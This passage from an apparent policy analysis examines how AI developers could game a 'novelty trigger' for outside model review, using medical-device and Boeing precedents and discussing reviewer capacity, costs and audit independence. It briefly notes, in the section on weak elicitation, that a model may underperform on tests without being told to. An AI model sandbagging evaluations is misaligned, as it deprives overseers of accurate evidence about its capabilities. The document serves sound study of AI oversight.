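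A developer could reply that an exempt model still goes through every stage of the process, because the developer identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and reports to the AI Office. On that reading, each release could become the reference for the next. Since the code lets developers ignore minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, all ten of Alder's releases might escape outside evaluation. A release could still lose the exemption by failing another similarity test, for example if it made a new kind of attack possible. The AI Office could close the gap by stating that an exempt model cannot be a reference.

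That would not deal with the exemption for models from before July 2025, which can be used as references without the full assessment. The developer only needs to be unaware of any problems with such a model, which is easy if nobody has tested it properly.

The exemption has no end date, so it could cover small, cheap models for years. A developer could also start a chain of small steps from an exempt model that was never assessed. If the AI Office accepted exempt models as references, Alder could start with a model from spring 2025 and end 22 per cent above it without any outside evaluation. An expiry date would solve the problem for new releases.

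### Choosing a favourable comparison

Artificial hips show what can go wrong when a manufacturer chooses its own references. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the DePuy ASR XL, which the FDA cleared in 2008, through 95 earlier devices. About 13 per cent of patients needed another operation within five years of surgery.

RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that earlier devices had each of the ASR XL hip's three main characteristics, but none had combined them. The researchers called this a "split predicate". The chain of comparisons ended with three hips from before 1976, which manufacturers had discontinued because patients so often needed repeat surgery. The ASR XL's high failure rate was visible after nine months in Australian records, so a clinical trial might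 have revealed it before the hip went on sale.

*The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* covers a network of 2,118 hip devices approved between 1976 and 2020. Manufacturers recalled 246 of them (11.6 per cent), including 34 for design problems. Of 51 devices approved in the year from May 2019, 32 had a direct or indirect link to a predicate recalled for a design problem. Many of these links may be harmless. One device in the network had 242 descendants, and a distant descendant need not share its ancestor's flaw.

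*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) provides stronger evidence from 156 devices that had the most serious type of recall between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44 per cent) had used a predicate with the same type of recall. Devices based on such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a serious recall later (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). The study does not show that manufacturers chose these predicates to escape scrutiny. RAPS noted that the FDA had to accept a recalled device as a predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered it off the market.

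Recall rates are a poor measure of how well review works. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* reports that 32 per cent of devices with full premarket approval had a recall within nine years, compared with 12.6 per cent of those with 510(k) clearance. The most likely explanation is that premarket approval covers riskier devices. The comparison therefore does not show that heavier review is useless, but it does not support the idea that it makes recalls rare either.

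Alder could also use a split reference, comparing Alder 3's chemistry with Alder 2's, its ability to work alone with a programming agent's, and its control of robots with a factory model's. Each ability would have a precedent, even though no assessed model had combined them. A rule can prevent this by requiring one reference model for the whole combination and letting reviewers reject the developer's choice. Reference models should also lose their status when serious problems are found, as they can under the European code.

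The register must also keep the evidence behind each reference. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each and found no public clinical data for any of them.

#### Selective reporting of benchmarks

A developer can also choose which results to report. Suppose it tests its new model five times, each time on 400 fresh tasks, and reports only the lowest score. If the model solves about half of the tasks, this lowers its apparent score by about three percentage points on average. Reporting the highest of five scores for the reference model raises that model's apparent score by about another three. A real lead of 12 points would then look like about six, below the eight-point margin in the procedure described earlier, although every reported score would be genuine.

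Companies usually have the opposite incentive when they advertise, because a large lead helps sales. Reviewers should therefore compare the results in an application with those in the company's announcements, and ask about any benchmark that appears in only one.

Selection can matter beyond benchmarks, as the unpublished monitoring examples in METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic showed. Withholding examples does not prove that a company meant to mislead, since it may have security reasons for doing so.

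The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* addresses selective reporting by requiring developers to give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks, explain how they ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. A novelty trigger could go further by setting the benchmarks and the number of runs before testing starts.

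Companies can also weaken a comparison together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards decline across the industry. If one company releases a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own equally dangerous model adds little risk.

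### Testing the model poorly

Weak elicitation lowers a new model's score without anyone falsifying a result. Staff can deny the model useful tools, stop it after an hour or count each refusal as an inability. They can also test the old model more thoroughly than the new one. An outsider who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the developer was careless, short of time or trying to avoid a review.

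Appendix 3.2 of the European code requires developers to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and to test it with tools and software equivalent to those customers are expected to use. The most useful check is to have outsiders repeat some of the tests with their own methods. If their scores are consistently higher, they should repeat the rest. A model may also underperform in tests without being told to, so its scores can be too low even when the developer wants accurate ones.

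Developers can also run a revealing test and withhold the result. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in internal documents for years but, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, never gave it to the FAA, because no specific rule required it to. A novelty trigger should therefore require developers to disclose unfavourable results even if nobody asks for them.

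If a trigger relies on developers to notice and report new capabilities, the easiest way to avoid it is not to look for them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The study assessed written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice, and several have since revised their frameworks. Still, a company that searches hard would face more reviews under such a trigger than one that does not. Requiring a minimum amount of open-ended testing would reduce that disadvantage.

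### Adding capability after the review

Even an honest review becomes outdated if the product changes. On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

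AI developers can change a model's abilities without retraining it. Suppose a model finds a working attack on 5 per cent of its attempts, and the user can easily check whether an attack works. Reviewers who allow one attempt will probably see a failure. If the developer later lets customers run 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent. Better tools can have a similar effect. Developers have good commercial reasons to add more attempts and better tools, so an upgrade after a review is not in itself evidence of gaming.

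Under the European code, if a deliberate change such as extra computation materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable, the developer must finish a new assessment before putting the change on the market. The rule's weakness is that the developer decides whether a change meets this test. Reviewers could instead set limits when they approve the model. For Alder 3, the approval might cover nine days of work, ten attempts at each experiment and a fixed list of equipment. Going beyond any of these would require another review.

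Limits work less well if Alder publishes the model's weights. Users could then add tools and computation without asking anyone, so reviewers would have to test the model with the best additions they could reasonably foresee.

### Using the model before anyone reviews it

A trigger tied to public release gives a developer a reason to delay the release and use the model internally. The model could spend months writing software, running experiments or helping train its successor. The companies that discovered the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 were testing unreleased models, so a capability can matter long before it reaches a customer.

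Delay can also put pressure on the reviewers. Boeing began building 787 wings without some of the copper foil that protected them from lightning before the FAA had approved the change. On 22 February 2019 an FAA office rejected the change because its experts thought it increased the risk of igniting the fuel tanks. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. One FAA official told the committee's staff that building the wings before approval was a way to game the system, because Boeing could argue that a refusal would cost it millions of dollars in scrapped wings. A more senior official saw nothing wrong with it, since Boeing took the financial risk and could not deliver the aircraft without approval.

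If Alder had already rebuilt its research around Alder 3 and signed contracts with customers, assessors would face similar pressure to find the model acceptable. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* reduces the problem by requiring lighter tests during development, at points that may depend on time, training compute or who has access. In its report, the developer must also describe how it has used the model, including to build or evaluate other models. But the lighter tests need not involve outsiders. A stronger rule would apply the novelty trigger when a model first gets access to important internal systems, or when more than a set number of employees can use it.

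### Exaggerating novelty

Some developers may want their models to count as new. If Birch could announce that government-approved assessors had found its model's abilities unprecedented, it might attract customers and investors. A review that delayed release would discourage false claims, but a large company might accept a month's delay for the publicity. Reviewers can limit the benefit by publishing what they tested and what the model did, without ranking it or calling it a breakthrough.

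An established company could also use the trigger against its competitors. It might lobby for a benchmark on which its own assessed model does well, or propose a list of known abilities so narrow that it excludes any rival's approach. It could keep the evidence behind its reference models secret. Competitors would then need a full review for abilities that the established company could add without one. The European code already has some of this effect, because developers can usually compare new models only with their own.

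Publishing test methods would help newcomers, and so would letting any company rely on the requirements reviewers set for an earlier model. A company that reports that a rival's model has an unprecedented capability should have to supply a test that others can repeat. Regulators should be more lenient with a developer that asks for a review of its own model because it cannot rule out a dangerous ability. If they penalised these requests whenever the ability turned out to be absent, developers would learn not to report their concerns.

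### Weaknesses that other triggers share

| Method | Novelty trigger | Danger threshold | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a new function as old | Vulnerable | Less vulnerable, because a test for the harm works whatever the function is called | Unaffected |
| Advancing in small steps | Vulnerable if each release can become the next baseline | Unaffected if the limit is fixed | Unaffected if the limit is fixed |
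| Choosing a favourable reference | Vulnerable | Vulnerable only if the limit depends on other models | Unaffected |
| Selective or weak testing | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Unaffected |
| Adding tools or computation later | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable, because the training total stays the same |
| Using the model before release | Vulnerable if release starts the review | Same | Same |
| Exaggerating | Vulnerable | Vulnerable to exaggerated danger | Hard to exploit, because the figure is easier to check |

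Misleading descriptions, small steps between releases and favourable choices of reference product are mainly problems for novelty triggers, because all three distort the comparison with earlier products. Drafters can greatly reduce these problems by fixing the baseline at the last fully assessed model and giving reviewers the final say over descriptions and reference products.

Poor testing is harder to fix. Replacing the novelty trigger with a danger threshold would not help, because both depend on accurate test scores. A compute threshold avoids the need for test scores, but a developer can stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American limit, and improve the model by other means.

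A novelty trigger and a danger threshold together give some protection against mistakes in either. Suppose a regulator wrongly lets Alder compare each of its ten releases with the previous one, and the scores rise from 50 to 61. Each increase is too small to set off the novelty trigger, but a danger threshold of 60 still requires review of the tenth release if Alder has tested it properly.

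## What the extra review costs and whether there are enough reviewers

Most safeguards against gaming take up reviewers' time, because someone has to repeat the developer's tests, retest the old model with the new tools and read the internal documents. A novelty trigger therefore needs enough qualified reviewers, and their work has to be worth the delay it causes. The best measurements of this kind of delay come from medical device reviews.

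### What being first costs a device maker

The economist Ariel Dora Stern compared how long the FDA took to approve the first device of each type with how long it took to approve later ones. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) reports that the first devices spent 34 per cent longer in review, a difference of 7.2 months. An earlier version, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), covers 847 high-risk devices of 249 types, which manufacturers submitted between 1977 and 2007. Only the first device of each type had a clear disadvantage.

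Every device in the data went through premarket approval, so the 7.2 months measures the delay from being first within the strictest route. It excludes any delay from being sent there instead of through a 510(k). Bringing a high-risk device to market cost about $94 million on average, and Stern estimated that the 7.2-month delay added at least $6.7 million in the cost of capital.

New drugs showed the opposite pattern, with each later drug for a disease waiting about 2 per cent longer than the one before. Drug trials follow a standard sequence, but device makers and the FDA often have to work out how to test a product before they can judge it.

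Stern tried to separate this uncertainty from the difficulty of understanding a new technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997, it put some later designs, such as those with two electrodes in the heart, in new categories. The first device in each new category still faced a delay, although officials had known the basic technology for years. Among heart devices generally, being first in an official category added five to seven months, while being the first of a broader technological kind had no detectable effect. The second result is weak evidence because its standard error was more than five months, so a sizeable effect can't be ruled out.

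Written guidance seemed to speed up approval considerably. Companies began submitting drug-eluting stents (small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine) in 2002, but the FDA did not publish its criteria for them until 2008. Average approval times then fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. Across nine categories of heart device, approval times were about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months, shorter after guidance. Only 15 of the applications came after the guidance, and by then officials also had more experience with the devices, so guidance may not explain the whole drop.

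Small firms were less likely to go first. In the heart device market, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition. The delay is a plausible reason, though firms with little money may avoid untested markets anyway.

More recent data suggest that the delay is avoidable. *Market competition among manufacturers of novel high-risk therapeutic devices*, by Rathi, Johnston and colleagues, covers 40 types of device that the FDA first approved between 2001 and 2018 and that later faced competition. It found no significant difference in median review time between the first device of each type and the next two. The FDA had given expedited review to 45 per cent of the first devices but only 12 per cent of the followers, which may have offset the extra work. With only 40 types, the study could also have missed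 a moderate difference.

These results suggest that much of the burden of a novelty trigger for AI would come from deciding how to test a new capability. Alder 3's reviewers might spend more time agreeing on what counts as safe unattended laboratory work than watching the model do it. In Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, Stern suggests that device firms help the FDA develop its criteria long before they apply. Such early work matters even more for AI, because a six-year wait for guidance, like the one for drug-eluting stents, would span many generations of models.

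### What longer tests are worth

A delay can be worthwhile if buyers learn something useful from the tests. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) studied this trade-off using coronary stents sold between 2004 and 2013. European rules required evidence of safety, while the FDA also required evidence that a stent worked well, usually from a large clinical trial.

European doctors had 39 stents to choose from on average, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier. But manufacturers had published a clinical trial for 20 per cent of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85 per cent of those the FDA had approved. The published trials of Europe-only stents were also smaller, with 280 patients on average, compared with 1,313 for the FDA-approved stents.

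To see whether the extra evidence mattered, Grennan and Town looked at stent use in European hospitals while American trials were still running. Use of the stents being tested in those trials grew and became steadier, as it would if doctors were learning from the results. Use of other stents showed neither change.

The study then estimated which trial length would maximise total surplus, the benefit to patients and manufacturers after costs. The best trials were at least 16 to 17 months longer than European rules required, and American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The study also estimated that European welfare would have fallen by 6.4 per cent if the United States had adopted Europe's lighter tests.

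A stent can stay useful for years, while a leading AI model may have a better successor within weeks, so these figures do not show that AI models need 16 months of testing. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never chose to use it. Buyers' caution protects those people less than it protects patients choosing a stent, which strengthens the case for compulsory tests.

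Longer stent trials were worth more when existing stents were already good, because patients lost less by waiting, and worth less when trials were expensive. Both factors also matter for AI. Someone who waits a month for a slightly better chatbot loses little, but a hospital waiting for the first model able to design a treatment may lose much more.

Grennan and Town also considered replacing some testing before sale with monitoring afterwards. In an extreme case, where monitoring was free and as informative as a trial, welfare rose by 15 to 18 per cent. In practice, European doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can keep much better records, but those records can replace a longer review only if outsiders see them and the company can still withdraw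 the model.

### Fitting reviews into a release schedule

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the fourth on 18 November. The European code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, so evaluating the four models one after another would take at least 16 weeks.

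The table illustrates what could happen if a company finished four models at even intervals over seven weeks and had to wait for outsiders to evaluate each model's cyber capabilities before releasing it. It does not describe the tests Google ran. In the last column, the third model is a large advance, while the second and fourth are close variants of the models before them. Reviewers need only five days to compare a variant with a model they have already assessed.

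| Model | Business day when ready | Wait with one team and four full reviews | Wait with two teams and four full reviews | Wait with one team and shared results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 20 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Second | 12 | 28 days | 20 days | 13 days |
| Third | 23 | 37 days | 20 days | 22 days |
| Fourth | 35 | 45 days | 20 days | 15 days |
| Average wait | | 32.5 days | 20 days | 17.5 days |
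| Reviewers' work | | 80 team-days | 80 team-days | 50 team-days |

A new model arrives every 12 days and a review takes 20, so with one team the queue grows by about eight days with every release. A second team removes the queue, but each review still takes 20 days. Sharing results between reviews gives the shortest average wait with only one team. The second model still waits 13 days, because reviewers cannot use the first as a reference until they finish assessing it.

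Real models can be hard to classify as advances or variants. Neon looks like a close variant of the earlier Gemini 4 Carbon because it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, only one point more, but it also cost about 17 per cent less per task, so the same budget would buy about 20 per cent more attempts at a cyberattack. A sensible comparison would measure both what the model could do in one attempt and what an attacker could do with a fixed budget.

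Starting the review earlier would reduce the wait further. If reviewers received a nearly finished model 20 business days before its planned release, the review would not have to delay the release. But the developer might keep changing the model during those four weeks, so reviewers would have to repeat the most important tests on the final version. The developer would also need a standing agreement with reviewers to avoid searching for new ones each time.

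Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of what customers lose while they wait. The index usually rises 14 points a year, so a four-week delay leaves them with a model about one point behind. The 45-day wait in the worst case leaves them about 2.4 points behind, and a delay of 7.2 months, like the one Stern's pioneers faced, would leave them more than eight points behind. A few weeks of review are therefore tolerable for most users, but delays as long as those for medical devices would keep them several releases behind.

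### What Anthropic's six-week delay shows

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Its median estimate was that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

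An effect this small is plausible because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors are still working. Reviewing one finished model for four weeks might slow overall progress even less, since the developer could train the next one in the meantime. The estimate therefore gives little reason to fear that one company's review would hold back the whole field, or to hope that it would give society much extra time.

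The estimate leaves out lost sales, the pay of reviewers and staff, and the value of whatever the company fixes while it waits, so it does not measure what review costs. It also concerns a pause in training by one company, whereas a novelty trigger would delay releases by every developer it covered. Lifland does not find the small effect reassuring. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, probably with international coordination.

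### How many reviewers there are

Frontier AI auditing has no established accreditation scheme, so there is no exact count of qualified organisations. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute are among the organisations that have recently tested frontier models before release or worked inside the companies that develop them. These organisations can't always substitute for one another, since a team that studies deception may have no biologists.

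A single fast-moving developer could use up much of this capacity. At the pace in the table, it would release about 22 models a year. If each model needed a 20-day evaluation for each of the four risks listed in the European code, the evaluations would take 1,760 team-days a year, or eight teams working 220 days each. With six people per team, as in METR's group at Anthropic, that makes 48 people, more than the 36 in the AI Office's evaluation unit. If half the evaluations were five-day comparisons instead, five teams would be enough.

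Most developers release major models less often, so these figures are closer to an upper limit for one company. They still show why triggering review for every small improvement would be unworkable. A shortage of evaluators would also weaken the European rule, because the code excuses developers who cannot find one.

#### Access and security

Besides expertise, reviewers need access to secrets. Deeper access makes them less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but Charnock and colleagues describe several risks. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Someone who can see the probabilities behind a model's choice of words may be able to work out details of its design. Reviewers who work for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

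Other industries handle similar problems with temporary accounts, records of every file opened, document rooms on company premises and confidentiality agreements. Reviewers can also examine some of a model's internal workings through a controlled interface without receiving a copy of its weights. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably make the risks manageable. Setting them up takes time, though, and the developer may be short of security staff. Standard contracts and a single contact person at each company would save some of that time.

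Security requirements could also reduce the number of reviewers. A university laboratory may have the best biologists but no secure computers, while a large security firm with secure computers may lack expertise in biology. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting such organisations work together, as a consortium or as contractor and subcontractor.

### Who pays the reviewers and who checks them

If Alder chooses and pays its own reviewer, the reviewer may worry about losing the next contract if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient one. They also call for a waiting period for staff who move between developers and reviewers, and for urgent work on other ways to pay for reviews. For example, developers could pay fees into a common fund that assigns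 the reviewers, much as device makers pay the FDA without choosing which official reads their application.

Reviewers' ties to a developer's competitors can also affect their judgement. Stern also studied votes by more than 1,500 members of FDA advisory committees, the outside experts who advise on new products. In a simple analysis, members with financial conflicts of interest were 18 per cent more likely to vote for a new device, and the pattern came from votes for products made by competitors of the companies they had ties to. Stern's explanation is that approving the first product clears a path for later ones, including those companies' own. An AI reviewer that also worked for Birch might likewise be lenient with Alder 3 if Birch planned to release a similar model next.

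Independence also depends on what happens after a bad report. Amodei has compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. A reviewer invited by a company can publish its concerns but can't impose a fine.

The White House accord requires its signatories to hire auditors by the end of December but doesn't say who is qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review, or give the reviewer a task too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs an audit firm that sells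 accredited AI reviews and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these rules out.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so a reviewer might qualify to assess cyber risks but not biological ones. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the reviewers and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would have final approval of the non-profit's standards.

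#### Four levels of assurance

Reviewers can also state how much confidence their review justifies. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, reviewers rely heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. At the highest, they can rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and Brundage and colleagues recommend research and pilot projects to develop them.

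Alder claims that its model never ordered from an unapproved supplier. A first-level reviewer might test the model and accept Alder's summary of its orders. A second-level reviewer could read the order logs and interview the laboratory staff. A fourth-level reviewer would also have to establish that nobody at Alder had altered the logs.

Regulators could also use the levels to allocate scarce reviewers, reserving the most experienced teams for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. But a law requiring the fourth level today would amount to a ban, because no reviewer could provide it.

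### Whether the extra review favours established companies

Under the European code, developers can rarely use a rival's model as a reference, because they would need its weights. Suppose Hazel and a start-up called Rowan finish equally capable small models, both much weaker than Hazel Large. Hazel uses Large as its reference and skips outside evaluation. Rowan has no earlier model and has no access to Large's weights, so it needs outside evaluation for all four risks.

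If each evaluation cost €250,000, Rowan would pay €1 million. That is 2 per cent of a €50 million budget but only 0.05 per cent of a €2 billion one. Rowan might also have to wait longer for a reviewer if the larger companies had already booked the best ones.

Part of this burden is justified, because nobody outside Rowan has checked its security or safeguards. The burden should also shrink after the first model, because Rowan can use that fully assessed model as a reference for the next.

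Stern's results suggest that a novelty trigger would not necessarily favour established companies. In the device market, pioneers faced the delay, and followers could benefit from published guidance. In the European system for AI, the first company also pays for a full review, but it keeps most of the benefit because its rivals cannot use the result. Whether the rule helps or harms newcomers therefore depends largely on how much reviewers publish.

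Shared tests would help most. Reviewers who had assessed Hazel Large could run the same tests on Rowan's model and tell Rowan whether its model scored lower than Large, without revealing anything else about Large. Some tests would have to stay confidential to prevent misuse or cheating, but a public body could run those for every developer.

Evidence from medical devices also supports lighter rules once a product type is familiar. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases where the FDA relaxed its rules for established types of device. More firms entered the market, and the quantity and quality of new technology rose, most of all among small firms and those with little regulatory experience. Because these device types were already established, the finding is better evidence for ending heavier review quickly than for skipping the first review.

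Small developers could also get direct help, such as lower fees or free testing by a public institute. Rathi and colleagues recommend government seed funding for small device firms and tax credits for developing competing products. Companies that go first might deserve compensation as well, since those that follow benefit from their work. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes an economic model in which three extra years of patent protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13 per cent. Longer patents would do little for an AI company whose model is out of date within months. Priority in the review queue, like the FDA's expedited reviews, would help it more.

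A time limit on reviews would protect small firms that cannot afford an open-ended wait, but lawmakers would have to decide what happens when it expires. Releasing the model automatically would repeat the weakness that Congress removed from the chemicals law in 2016. Making the developer wait indefinitely would penalize it for the reviewers' lack of staff. One compromise would be to refund the fee and allow a limited release to supervised customers while the review continues. The time limit should pause while reviewers wait for the developer's answers, or a developer could get its limited release by replying slowly.

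## Whether escalation should be automatic, and the main alternatives

Outside review takes weeks of work by experts who are in short supply, so somebody has to choose which models get it. Under an automatic rule, lawmakers make that choice in advance. If a model exceeds the baseline, outsiders review it, even if neither the developer nor any official is worried. Only the start of the review is automatic, and the reviewers may find nothing wrong.

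### The case for an automatic rule

Alder's staff know more about Alder 3 than anyone else, but they have a launch date to meet, and they lose weeks if they decide the model needs outside review. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a related problem. If a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to investigate those properties. An automatic trigger for new abilities avoids this problem only if outsiders help establish what is new, because developers can also avoid looking for new abilities.

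Commitments that developers can change themselves may also weaken under commercial pressure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants enforceable federal rules, argues that all three leading companies have dropped or sidestepped safety promises within the past two years. Anthropic's decision to drop its fourfold-compute rule and its promise to pause fits that description, but a company may also change a commitment because it was badly designed. ARI's argument supports binding rules over voluntary ones, but it doesn't favor a novelty trigger over a danger threshold, since either could be binding.

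The argument that applies most directly to novelty is that missing evidence is itself a reason to investigate. The precautionary principle in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* rests on this idea. Signatories also agree to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks, rather than consider only harms that have already happened.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, applies the evidence dilemma to state law. It notes that some risks that were hypothetical a few years ago now have documented cases, including models that exploited unknown software flaws. Automatic review partly resolves the dilemma, because it collects evidence without committing anyone to a permanent restriction. If Alder 3 proved harmless, the public would still have a test for the next laboratory model. Singer and colleagues prefer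 SB 53's combination of disclosure and public checks.

### The case against

The most basic objection to automatic escalation is that a new ability need not be dangerous. The first model to translate a rare language well or to design a better dye would be unprecedented. Lawmakers could limit the trigger to abilities that could plausibly cause serious harm, but someone would then have to judge which abilities qualify, so the rule would no longer be fully automatic.

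Even abilities that sound dangerous may do more good than harm. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that new cyber capabilities are "not obviously bad for safety". Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI may help them less than it helps defenders. Saxe adds that for several years AI has been able to help attackers deceive people, but it has not transformed their operations.

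That record is only weak evidence about models that find thousands of serious software flaws. Saxe is also arguing mainly against restricting access, and a review that does not delay release does not restrict access. But if developers must wait for the result before releasing a model, defenders must also wait to use it. Regulators could reduce this problem by letting selected defenders use the model during the review, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

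Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that a fixed compute threshold could divert regulators from the most serious risks, because it covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. A novelty trigger would have the same problem if every record-breaking result led to a review. A biologist who spends four weeks confirming that a new chemistry skill is harmless cannot use that time to examine a model that might help someone make a toxin.

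### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Review pays when

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance of a serious hazard that the developer has not detected, r is the chance that review prevents the harm, L is the loss if the harm happens and c is the cost of the review, including delay.

Suppose Alder 3 has a 1 per cent chance of such a hazard, review has a 30 per cent chance of preventing the harm, and the loss would be $10 billion. The expected benefit of review is 0.01 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $30 million, so a review that costs $10 million is worthwhile. The table varies only p, the probability of the hazard.

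| Chance of a serious undetected hazard | Expected benefit of review | Worth $10 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $300 million | Yes |
| 1% | $30 million | Yes |
| 0.1% | $3 million | No |
| 0.01% | $300,000 | No |

The review is worthwhile if more than one novel model in 300 hides a serious hazard, so people who put the rate at one in 100 and at one in 1,000 should reach opposite conclusions about it. Experience will not settle the question soon, because even after 300 novel models in a row without such a hazard, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100.

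The trigger can be useful if novel models are more likely than others to have an undetected hazard, even if few of them do. Suppose developers release 100 models, of which 20 are novel, and the average chance of a hazard is 0.2 per cent. If novelty has nothing to do with hazards, reviewing a novel model is worth $6 million, less than it costs. If 80 per cent of the hazards are in the novel models, each of those has a 0.8 per cent chance of one, and reviewing it is worth $24 million. Reviewing one of the other 80 is worth only $1.5 million. The critics' point that most new abilities are harmless is true in both cases, so it doesn't settle whether the trigger is useful.

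The result also depends on the possible loss and on r. If the possible loss were $1 trillion, a hazard in one model in 30,000 would justify review, so an advocate could justify almost any review by imagining a large enough disaster. Reviewers who cannot block a release prevent harm only if somebody acts on their report. If this limit lowered r from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, the review of Alder 3 would be worth $5 million, half its cost.

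When qualified reviewers are scarce, reviewing one model can mean turning away another. Suppose the only qualified team reviews a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of a hazard, for an expected benefit of $3 million. If it has to turn away a model with a 1 per cent chance to do so, it gives up an expected $30 million, and the first review is a mistake even if it costs nothing to carry out.

### Models that follow the leader

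A trigger based only on new capabilities can miss a model that matches an earlier one but has weaker safeguards. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the clearest examples because they often match the abilities of the best closed models a few months later.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. He counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as each open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored level with Claude Fable 5.1, which put it 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

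The estimate also depends on the test.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall score, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Cyber capabilities of two recent models | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
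| Same analysis | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber capabilities through most of 2025, so the gap in that field has narrowed.

If regulators compare each new model with the best model ever assessed, a follower does not count as novel under any of these lag estimates. It would count as novel if they compared it only with models that have been on the market for at least 12 months, because every estimated lag is shorter than a year. But that baseline would also send most other leading models to review.

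#### From Mythos to Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Three months before the launch, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Mythos was the first model to complete UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

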